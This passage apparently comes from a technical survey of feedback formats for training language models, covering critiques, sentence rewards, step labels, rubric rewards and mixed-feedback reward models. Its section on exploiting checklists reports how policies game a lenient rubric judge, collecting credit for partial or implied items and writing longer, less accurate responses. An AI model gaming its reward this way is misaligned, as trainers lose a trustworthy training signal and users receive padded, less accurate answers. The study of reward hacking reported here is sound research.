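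Generating more drafts and critiques raised the Nemotron model's Arena-Hard score to 91.0. Picking the best of 16 ordinary responses, which took about as much computation, gave 88.5. In a small human evaluation of a scaled-up version, annotators preferred the improved response on 16 prompts and the original on 7, and rated the two about the same on 21. With so few prompts, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 by a sign test).

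Developers can also train a model on the improved responses, so that it no longer needs critiques when in use. This is close to what Scheurer and colleagues did with revised summaries. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena-Hard after this training, but the stronger Nemotron model had written the first drafts, so Llama also learned from a better model. When the Nemotron model trained on improved versions of its own responses, its score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. A reward model had helped to choose these responses, so the gain can't be attributed to the critiques alone.

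### Slow to write and hard to check

Critiques take much longer to collect than comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues timed the same annotators on three tasks, leaving out times below 20 seconds or above seven minutes.

| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two summaries | 61.5 s |
| Writing feedback on one summary | 182.5 s |
| Writing an ideal summary | 195.5 s |

An annotator could make about three comparisons in the time it took to write one critique. Writing a critique was only 7% faster than writing an ideal summary, which weakens the argument that critiques save time over corrected responses. The gap may be wider for long responses, since these summaries had at most 48 tokens. The summaries, critiques, comparisons and human evaluations cost $40,000 in total. At three minutes each, the roughly 245,000 critiques in HelpSteer3 would have taken more than 12,000 hours, and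 they were much longer than the critiques of summaries.

A critique can also be too vague to use. Wang and colleagues found that many of their feedback model's critiques described a response without saying how to improve it. They generated 16 critiques to get about four that they considered effective, and identified these partly by looking for words such as "however" and "lack". In mathematics, when Luo and colleagues replaced precise reviewer-style comments with casual ones, average accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the untrained model's 27.0%.

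A wrong critique may do more harm than a wrong choice between two responses. If an annotator believes a soft-boiled egg takes two minutes, the revised response will recommend two minutes, and the model will train on a specific mistake it might never have made by itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that training models to respond to full critiques can also teach them to follow incorrect ones.

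Such mistakes are difficult to find because researchers can't measure agreement between two paragraphs as easily as agreement between two choices, so they often use simpler labels. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on the helpfulness phrase at the start of each critique, which is effectively a five-point rating. Scheurer and colleagues selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on comparisons, and also read samples of their feedback. These checks can miss an error in the explanation, because two people can give the same rating for different reasons.

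Many recent experiments avoid the cost by using models as critics. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments for Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques for Song and colleagues, and Qwen3 32B made the edits for Misra and colleagues. Their results show that models can learn from clear, relevant text, but human feedback may be less helpful. Even the casual comments in mathematics came from GPT-5-nano imitating a user, and all of them were about the response, whereas most follow-up messages from real users in WildChat contained no feedback.

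## Marking parts of a response and judging separate qualities

Response B to the egg question has three sentences, and only the second is wrong. A thumbs-down or a lost comparison applies to all three, so a reward model needs many other examples to learn that the boiling time was the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as responses get longer. Annotators can reduce it by marking the faulty sentence, or by judging qualities such as accuracy and relevance separately. A mark contains less detail than a written critique but is much easier to turn into a number.

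### A reward for each sentence

A language model writes one token at a time, and reinforcement learning can attach a reward to any of them. Ordinary RLHF attaches the reward model's number to the last token only. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, attach a reward to the end of each segment, so the reward for token $t$ is

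$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for quality $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Suppose one reward model checks relevance with a weight of 0.3, another checks facts with a weight of 0.5, and each gives +1 for a sound sentence and −1 for a faulty one. Response B would then get these rewards:

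| Sentence of B | Relevance | Facts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs make a lovely breakfast | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Cook for twelve minutes | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Hold under cold water | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |

PPO scores each token by comparing the rewards that come after it with a separate value model's prediction. The penalty for the second sentence therefore can't count against the later advice on peeling. It does affect earlier tokens, but less the further back they are. With the setting Wu and colleagues chose, a token 20 places earlier gets about 36% of the effect. A value model could in principle learn to locate the fault from a single final reward, because its prediction should drop as soon as the policy writes "twelve". Sentence rewards provide the fault's location directly.

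The DPO loss has no place for such marks, because it gives every token in a response the same weight.

### Marked errors in long responses

Wu and colleagues first tested whether the timing of the reward matters, using GPT-2 Large and prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective, a classifier trained on human toxicity labels, supplied the reward. One version of the policy got a single reward for the whole response, and the other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward apart from a constant, so the versions differed mainly in when the policy received the reward. The average toxicity of the worst of four responses fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The researchers tuned the two versions separately, which may account for some of the difference.

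In their second experiment, a model based on T5-large answered factual questions from Wikipedia passages, and 15 selected crowdworkers marked three types of error. They highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted whether the response left out information. Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed much more often on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant (83%) and whether a sentence contained a factual error (92%). The researchers therefore trained the reward models on those larger units.

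Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one response to a question, and about the same time to compare four responses, which produced six pairs. Writing a response from scratch took about 15 minutes.

Wu and colleagues still trained the reward model for completeness on pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They built the pairs from corrected responses that the workers wrote. The model correctly predicted which of two responses was more complete 70.9% of the time. A reward model trained on the workers' overall comparisons correctly predicted their choices only 57.2% of the time, not much better than guessing.

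Workers found that, after reinforcement learning, the policy trained on marks made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text than the policy trained on comparisons. They judged its responses more complete in 19.5% of 200 cases and less complete in 9.5%. Their overall preference was weaker. They preferred its responses in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with the rest tied, and this difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison-trained policy also learned from a poor reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that marks beat comparisons when both are reliable.

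### Labelling the steps of a solution

Mathematics suits this kind of feedback because a solution divides naturally into steps, and one wrong step can make the rest wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

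The researchers used labels only up to the first wrong step. Without a known final result to check against, an annotator has to find a mistake to show that a solution is wrong, so recording its position adds little work. They also chose solutions that their current reward model had scored highly but that reached a wrong result. In a smaller simulation, random sampling needed about 2.6 times as many labels as this method.

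A reward model trained on the labels, known as a process reward model, predicts the chance that each step is correct. Multiplying these chances gives a score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 10%, the score drops to 0.08.

For each of 500 test problems, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions with a model based on GPT-4. The process reward model's top choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 69.6% for choosing the most common final answer. The two reward models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions. The labels in that experiment came from the large process reward model instead of people.

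These figures measure how well a reward model picks from existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the policy with reinforcement learning. They also note that research from 2022 had found similar final performance with both kinds of supervision on easier school mathematics.

Later researchers mostly tried to avoid the cost of human step labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common approach, used in Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues a partial solution many times. If six of eight continuations from one step reach the correct answer but only one of eight from the next step does, that next step is probably wrong. This method requires only the correct final answer. But a capable model may recover from a mistake, so a wrong step can still look correct.

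*LeanPRM* (2026) lists tree search as a way to label steps on a larger scale, but bases its own labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites research in which existing process reward models, which learn to score individual steps, typically failed to generalise to harder mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that because such a model is still learned, a policy can exploit its errors as it can those of an ordinary reward model.

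### DPO on single steps

Suppose the task is to find the price of ten eggs when six cost £3. Two solutions correctly work out that one egg costs 50p, but one concludes that ten cost £5 and the other £6. If the solutions word the correct step differently, ordinary DPO makes the losing solution's wording of that step less probable, along with its wrong answer. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) gives this penalty on correct early steps as one reason DPO does less well on long reasoning.

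Step-DPO, a method from 2024, compares only the next step after a shared, correct beginning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a similar loss. If $s_{<k}$ is the shared beginning and $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the chosen and rejected next steps, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(s_c\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_c\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(s_r\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_r\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

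This is the original DPO loss with the shared steps added to the prompt. The normalising term now depends on both the prompt and the shared steps, and it still cancels because these are the same for both next steps. Step-level DPO therefore still needs pairs, which are harder to obtain than ordinary ones because someone has to find the first mistake and supply a correct step to replace it. PRM800K's negative labels locate the mistake but don't include the replacement.

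In most of this research, programs or models build the pairs. *nvBench 2.0* (2025), a dataset of requests for charts, includes the correct steps, so the researchers could find the first error in a model's steps and pair that step with the correct one.

According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Step-DPO uses stronger language models to tell right steps from wrong ones, while other methods use tree search. Step-Controlled DPO, described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), creates the wrong versions by introducing errors at chosen steps. *Full-Step-DPO* trains on every step, with rewards from a process reward model, which gives up some of DPO's simplicity. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) samples new step pairs from the current policy in each round, because fresh responses help here too. Step-KTO,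 also covered in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, applies KTO's loss to steps and adds feedback on the final result.

A token-level loss could give each token's log-ratio its own weight, but people or a model would have to supply the weights. Highlighted text could provide only rough ones, because the workers in Wu and colleagues' study rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. The original DPO derivation relies on the plain sum over tokens, so it would not automatically cover a weighted sum.

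### Checklists as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics as rewards for tasks without a checkable result. A rubric here is a checklist of what a good response to one particular prompt must contain, rather than a description of the grades on a rating scale. A judge model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

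where $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for the egg question might look like this:

| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a time that leaves the yolk runny | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says to put the egg into boiling water | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
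| Says to cool the egg afterwards | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Helps with peeling | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids unsafe advice | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The weights add up to 3.6. Response A earns 3.3 of that total, a reward of 0.92, and B earns 2.6, a reward of 0.72. Reinforcement learning can use these rewards directly. Researchers have also used rubrics to build pairs for DPO, though the pairs leave out the verdicts on individual items.

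Doctors wrote the rubric items for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. To create rubrics for training, Gunjal and colleagues mostly used language models, guided by reference responses. These rubrics covered about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts and averaged 7.5 items each. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Besides the weighted total, they tried showing the judge model the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. The table compares its scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, after training on 3,500 others, with the scores from training on ratings given without a rubric.

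| Source of the judge model's rating | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Response alone | 23.9% |
| Response and a reference response | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference response | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference response | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly helped compared with rating the response alone. But a reference response without a rubric helped almost as much as a rubric without a reference response. The difference was only 0.3 points, which doesn't support the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method was significantly better. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, and the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores. The relative gain of up to 7% over direct ratings on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is therefore useful additional evidence for rubrics.

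Checking items separately takes many judgements. With 16 responses to each prompt and 7.5 items per rubric, one prompt needs 120 verdicts. A small project can still keep the cost low. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on judgements for 50 training steps, using 402 prompts with expert-written criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined.

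Smaller judge models can reduce the cost further. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts took 10.7 times as long, and the policy trained with it scored 0.594.

### How policies exploit a checklist

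A policy can earn credit for a rubric item without satisfying it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened. At regular intervals, they counted the items for which the training judge had newly given the policy credit but which three stronger judge models all rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, so some of their training rewards may have been undeserved.

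The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a judge accepted a response that met only part of an item. For example, it might give credit for "says to cool the egg and explains why" when the response only says to cool it. In the second, it gave credit for something the response had only implied. In the third, it accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge.

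An accurate judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger training judge, judge models that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy, while those without them preferred the original model. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because most items reward a response for including something, which encourages longer responses with more claims. Their evidence is a correlation. In the egg example, no item penalises false statements about anything but the boiling time or safety.

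### Choosing the weights

Checking qualities separately still leaves the problem of combining them. A response that gives the right boiling time but leaves out the cooling and peeling advice would get 2.6 out of 3.6, or 0.72, the same as response B. Most people would prefer the incomplete response because it gets them a runny yolk. If the essential item had a weight of 5 instead of 1, the incomplete response would get 0.87 and B only 0.34. Neither set of weights follows from the verdicts, so somebody has to decide how much each item matters.

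The same arithmetic is more worrying in medicine. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, on the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe acidosis, has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. With their training weights, a response that recommended the wrong dose but satisfied every other item would still get 81% of the points.

Small changes in weights can also change a policy's behaviour considerably. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of their model with different weights for relevance but the same weights for facts and completeness. The second column of the table is calculated from their reward formula, assuming a sentence with no commas or semicolons. The other columns show how the reward models scored the trained policies and how long the responses were.

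| Weight on relevance | Reward for a true but irrelevant sentence | Relevant parts | Sentences without factual errors | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.1 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 76% |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 100% |
| 0.2 | +0.3 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 111% |

All three versions reward true but irrelevant sentences, which probably helps explain why responses grew longer as the weight on relevance fell. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages. A developer can adjust the weights to suit different users, but has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter response. HelpSteer2's formula for combining helpfulness, correctness and coherence involves the same kind of choice.

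Letting a judge model weigh the items avoids setting weights by hand, but makes it harder to see why a response got its reward. The labels that mark which items are essential may not help much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them, the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate the weights with a statistical theory developed for exams. An exam question that separates strong students from weak ones is a better measure of ability than one that everybody gets right. Their method similarly gives more weight to items that distinguish between the policy's current responses. It scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average across four sets of tasks, and it can also reduce the number of judgements. But it assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality. When accuracy and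 brevity conflict, it can identify the items that separate the responses, but it can't determine which quality a user should care about more.

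## Combining several kinds of feedback

Developers may collect comparisons, corrections and ratings, and want to train one reward model on all of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general theory that allows this. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people choose an option more often when it leads to a higher reward.

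### Feedback as a choice

For each kind of feedback, researchers have to specify the set of options, $\mathcal{C}$, and a grounding function, $\psi$, which links each option to a response. The chance that a person chooses option $c$ is then

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{e^{\,b\,r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\,b\,r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The constant $b$ describes how careful the person is. When $b$ is 0, they choose at random, and as $b$ grows, they choose the best option more reliably. If the options are responses A and B and $b$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

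Jeon and colleagues wrote about robots, where the options a person is choosing between are often less obvious. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Someone who demonstrates a task has in effect chosen that demonstration over every other way of doing it.

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each possible reward function by multiplying it by the probability of the feedback under that function, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is known, their probabilities can be multiplied together, even if they come in different forms.

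Suppose only two reward functions are possible for the egg question. One rewards accuracy, giving 1 to response A, −1 to response B and 1 to a corrected B that says "six minutes". The other rewards friendliness, giving −1 to A and 1 to both versions of B. Jeon and colleagues treat an improved version as the winner of a comparison with the original, so the formula covers both the comparison and the correction directly.

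Ratings need more work. Jeon and colleagues' list of feedback types doesn't include numerical ratings. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, add them by making each possible rating an option, but they link every option to the same response. Taken literally, the formula would then make every rating equally likely, whatever the reward. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use a form of ordinal regression instead. The annotator perceives the reward with some random error and gives a rating of $k$ if the result falls between two cutpoints, $t_{k-1}$ and $t_k$:

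$$P(\text{rating}=k)=\sigma(t_k-r)-\sigma(t_{k-1}-r)$$

The lowest cutpoint is minus infinity, the highest is infinity, and the others are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If both reward functions are equally plausible at first, the three records change the belief as follows.

| Feedback | Its probability if accuracy matters | Its probability if friendliness matters | Belief in accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
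| A preferred to B | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| "Twelve" changed to "six" in B | 88% | 50% | 93% |
| B rated 2 out of 5 | 24% | 11% | 97% |

The correction is weaker evidence than the comparison because the two versions of B are equally friendly. An annotator who cared only about friendliness would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

A real reward model has far more than two possible settings, so developers usually look for the single setting that makes all the feedback most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of the records' probabilities into a sum of losses, one for each record.

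The formula can also help decide what feedback to ask for next. In small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, Jeon and colleagues simulated a user who never made mistakes. Demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustments. The RLHF recipe follows a similar order, with example responses first and comparisons afterwards.

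### When the assumptions are wrong

Researchers usually can't see which options a person considered. Suppose an annotator corrects B's boiling time and leaves the cheerful opening alone. If researchers assume the annotator chose between the original and the corrected version, the correction provides no evidence about the opening. If they assume the annotator considered every possible edit, keeping the opening counts as evidence that the annotator liked it, even though the annotator may just have stopped after fixing the serious mistake. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the options can lead to worse conclusions about the reward.

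Approval labels have the same difficulty. Jeon and colleagues cite research in which people rewarded or punished an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat approval as a choice between what the agent did and what the person expected. For a thumbs-up, this gives

$$P(\text{thumbs-up})=\sigma\big(b\,[\,r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{expected}})\,]\big)$$

A user who has become used to excellent responses might give a thumbs-down to a response they would have approved of a year earlier. The baselines in KTO and DRO have a similar role to the response a user expects, but neither method measures users' expectations.

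A wrong value of $b$ makes the method too confident or too cautious. If $b$ were really 0.2, the comparison in the example should raise the belief in accuracy from 50% to 60%, not 88%. With several kinds of feedback, these constants also determine how much each kind counts. Someone has to set or estimate how noisy each kind is, which has much the same effect as choosing weights by hand, although Baur and colleagues present their method as removing that need.

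The independence assumption is also doubtful when one person supplies several records. An annotator who believes that soft-boiled eggs take twelve minutes would prefer B, give it a high rating and might edit A to say twelve minutes. The formula would count this one mistake as three pieces of evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than one a designer would have written by hand.

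### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. In six of the environments, simulated bodies learned to walk, run or swim; one was a robot-arm task, and three were driving tasks. None of the tasks involved language. A program, not people, produced all the feedback from each environment's true reward or from the behaviour of well-trained agents (called "experts" in the paper).

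| Feedback | How the program produced it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a clip from 1 to 10 by its total reward | Squared error |
| Comparison | Picked the clip with the higher total reward | Bradley–Terry |
| Demonstration | Showed an expert's clip, which counted as better than random behaviour | Bradley–Terry |
| Correction | Replayed a clip's starting point with an expert, and kept the new clip if it was better | Bradley–Terry |
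| Description | Gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive comparison | Picked the group with the higher average reward | Bradley–Terry |

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, using about 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or 10,000 groups, and then trained agents on the predicted rewards. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons in many environments. The two kinds of description generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in the swimming task. In three environments, some agents performed as well as the experts, but in others, such as swimming, the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

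The success of descriptions is weak evidence of how well they would work with human annotators. Each description gave the reward model an almost direct reading of the true reward for one kind of situation, while a comparison gave it one bit of information about two whole clips. A person would have had to score 10,000 groups of situations accurately, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback would be difficult to collect. The ratings were also unusually good because the program applied the same scale to every clip, unlike a group of real annotators.

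Metz and colleagues added random noise to the rewards behind the feedback to imitate human error. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Agents often still learned well from these less accurate reward models, and moderate noise sometimes helped, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly affected pairs of similar quality, so training relied more on pairs with a clear difference.

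Performance fell for every kind of feedback when there was less of it, though it fell less for comparisons than for ratings and descriptions. The researchers caution that the way they shrank the datasets may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage.

Finally, Metz and colleagues combined all six reward models by rescaling their predictions and averaging them. They also tried giving more weight to reward models that were more certain. In the running task HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. In the walking task Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. One reason may be that a weak kind of feedback can lower the performance of the whole combination. In early tests on a version of the running task, every pair of feedback types without corrections beat each of its two types alone, but adding corrections, the weakest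 type there, made larger combinations worse. Adding more kinds of feedback therefore doesn't always help, at least when they are weighted equally.

### One shared reward

Averaging may be part of the problem, because reward models trained separately can differ in scale as well as in which behaviour they favour. Baur and colleagues instead trained a single reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, which are moments when a supervisor would have halted the agent. Each kind of feedback has its own probability formula, as in Jeon and colleagues' theory. In two grid worlds, the single reward model scored 100 and 95, while averaging separate models scored 55 and 47. On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about what training on the true reward achieves.

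The benefit of combining several kinds of feedback was less consistent. In a spacecraft-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 116 and all four kinds together scored 94. The main experiments also gave the combined model more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the tasks with continuous movement, but using only one informative kind was often better in the grid worlds.

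Combining several kinds of feedback did protect against some wrong assumptions. The researchers made one kind of feedback noisier or less predictable than the reward model assumed. When they did this to comparisons, ratings or stops in two of the grid worlds, the model trained on all four kinds kept at least 90% of its performance, while models trained only on the affected kind kept between 22% and 79%. But when they did it to demonstrations, the combined model kept only 38% to 50%, so one influential kind of feedback could still spoil the result. These experiments also used simulated feedback and no language tasks.

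### Matching the feedback to the prompt

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, did test a combination of feedback types on language tasks. They started with Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and took 10,000 prompts each from datasets for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. GPT-3.5 supplied all the feedback, so this study had no human annotators either.

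The researchers choose one kind of feedback for each prompt according to how uncertain the model is. Vicuna writes a response, and they calculate the response's perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. The perplexity would be 2 if each token had a probability of one half, and 10 if each had a probability of one tenth. They divide the prompts into three equal groups by perplexity.

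For the least uncertain group, GPT-3.5 writes a critique and Vicuna uses it to revise its response. For the middle group, GPT-3.5 rewrites the response itself. For the most uncertain group, Vicuna writes two responses and GPT-3.5 picks the better one.

This assignment came from a preliminary study of 500 other prompts. Yu and colleagues estimated Vicuna's uncertainty about the winner of each pair and subtracted the uncertainty that an ideally trained model would have. A large difference means that Vicuna can learn a lot from the pair. Critiques had only a slight advantage in the least uncertain group.

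Yu and colleagues turned all the feedback into pairs before training. They treated a response revised by either model as better than the original, so neither the reward model nor the DPO loss used the text of the critiques. They used the pairs for DPO and to train a reward model for PPO. The table shows the average scores GPT-4 gave the trained models across the three tasks. Vicuna scored 3.23 before training.

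| Feedback | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Revisions only | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Comparisons only | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| One kind per prompt, at random | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three kinds for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| One kind per prompt, by uncertainty | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Mixing the kinds of feedback didn't help by itself. The random mixture scored almost exactly the average of the three single kinds, and collecting all three for every prompt did worse than using comparisons alone. The improvement came from matching the kind of feedback to the prompt. With DPO, matching beat the best single kind on every task. With PPO, it gained 0.28 points on summaries but only 0.08 on questions and 0.02 on dialogue.

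Differences between tasks, as well as uncertainty, may explain the result. With DPO, comparisons were the best single kind of feedback for summaries, and revisions were the best for questions. If the three tasks had different typical perplexities, sorting prompts by perplexity would also have partly sorted them by task. Testing a version that chose one kind of feedback for each task would have helped separate the two effects.

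When both methods received the same pairs, DPO gained more than RLHF from the matched mixture. RLHF therefore doesn't automatically make better use of mixed feedback.

### Obstacles with real annotators

Different kinds of feedback put rewards on different scales. A regression reward model might give A and B scores of 4 and 2, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons might give them −3.1 and −3.9. In a plain average, the first model's gap would count two and a half times as much, even if its ratings were less reliable. Metz and colleagues subtracted each reward model's running average and divided by its running standard deviation, which makes the scales similar but doesn't show which model is more reliable. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in HelpSteer2-Preference by training one model on ratings and then on comparisons, and Zhao and colleagues used agreed ratings to anchor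 a scale built from comparisons.

Each kind of feedback also has its own biases, so different kinds often conflict. Bansal and colleagues' ratings and comparisons gave different results for about 60% of pairs, counting ties. Revisions can introduce another bias, because the better response in each pair has a different writer from the worse one. *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (2023), an earlier paper by Yu and colleagues' group, prompts the model to correct mistakes and add missing information when it revises a response. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to prefer longer responses, or GPT-3.5's style, rather than the improvements themselves.

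People also have limited time and attention. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* argues that editing responses often takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale, while highlighting good and bad passages takes less effort. Yu and colleagues' mixture would take human annotators about 2.4 times as long as comparisons alone, based on the times Scheurer and colleagues measured for summaries and assuming a revision takes as long as writing an ideal summary. If one annotator gives every kind of feedback on the same response, the later judgements may add little, because people try to stay consistent with what they have just entered.

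This helps explain why researchers often simulate mixed feedback. Metz and colleagues note that an earlier platform, Uni-RLHF, described five kinds of feedback but had annotated datasets for only two. A year later, Baur and colleagues still relied on simulation and left human feedback to future work. For text, the HelpSteer datasets come closest to what such research needs. HelpSteer2 has human ratings, comparisons and written reasons for the same pairs, and HelpSteer3 has critiques and edits. But neither covers approval labels or marked sentences, and the two use different responses, so researchers can't use them to compare all the main formats on equal terms.

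### From mixed feedback to DPO pairs

Yu and colleagues could use DPO because each of their records produced a pair directly. A lone rating or thumbs-up doesn't, but it can still influence DPO through a reward model. For a mixture of comparisons, corrections and ratings, the reward model's loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\;-\sum_{\text{ratings}}\log\big[\sigma(t_k-r(x,y))-\sigma(t_{k-1}-r(x,y))\big]$$

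The first sum covers comparisons and corrections, which DPO could also use directly. The second contains the rewards of single responses, which DPO can't use. A separate reward model can learn from both.

Developers then sample several responses to each new prompt from the current policy and score them with the reward model. If four responses to a question about poached eggs score 1.8, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.9, developers can use the first as the chosen response and the last as the rejected one. They can train on this pair with the original DPO loss, although nobody has judged either response.

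The pair also doesn't record how uncertain the scores were. The label is the same whether the reward model learned from hundreds of consistent judgements or a few contradictory ones. Developers could discard pairs with close scores, or use a loss that targets the difference between the scores, as some variants of DPO do. Neither remedy helps if the reward model scores the worse response much higher. If it learned from revisions that longer responses are better, it will pass that preference on through every pair it labels.

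In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, DPO with fresh responses and a reward model's labels roughly matched reinforcement learning, which suggests that the second half of this process works well. Labeling fresh pairs with Wang and colleagues' best reward model, which learned from both ratings and comparisons, and then training DPO on them would test more directly whether DPO can benefit from mixed human feedback.
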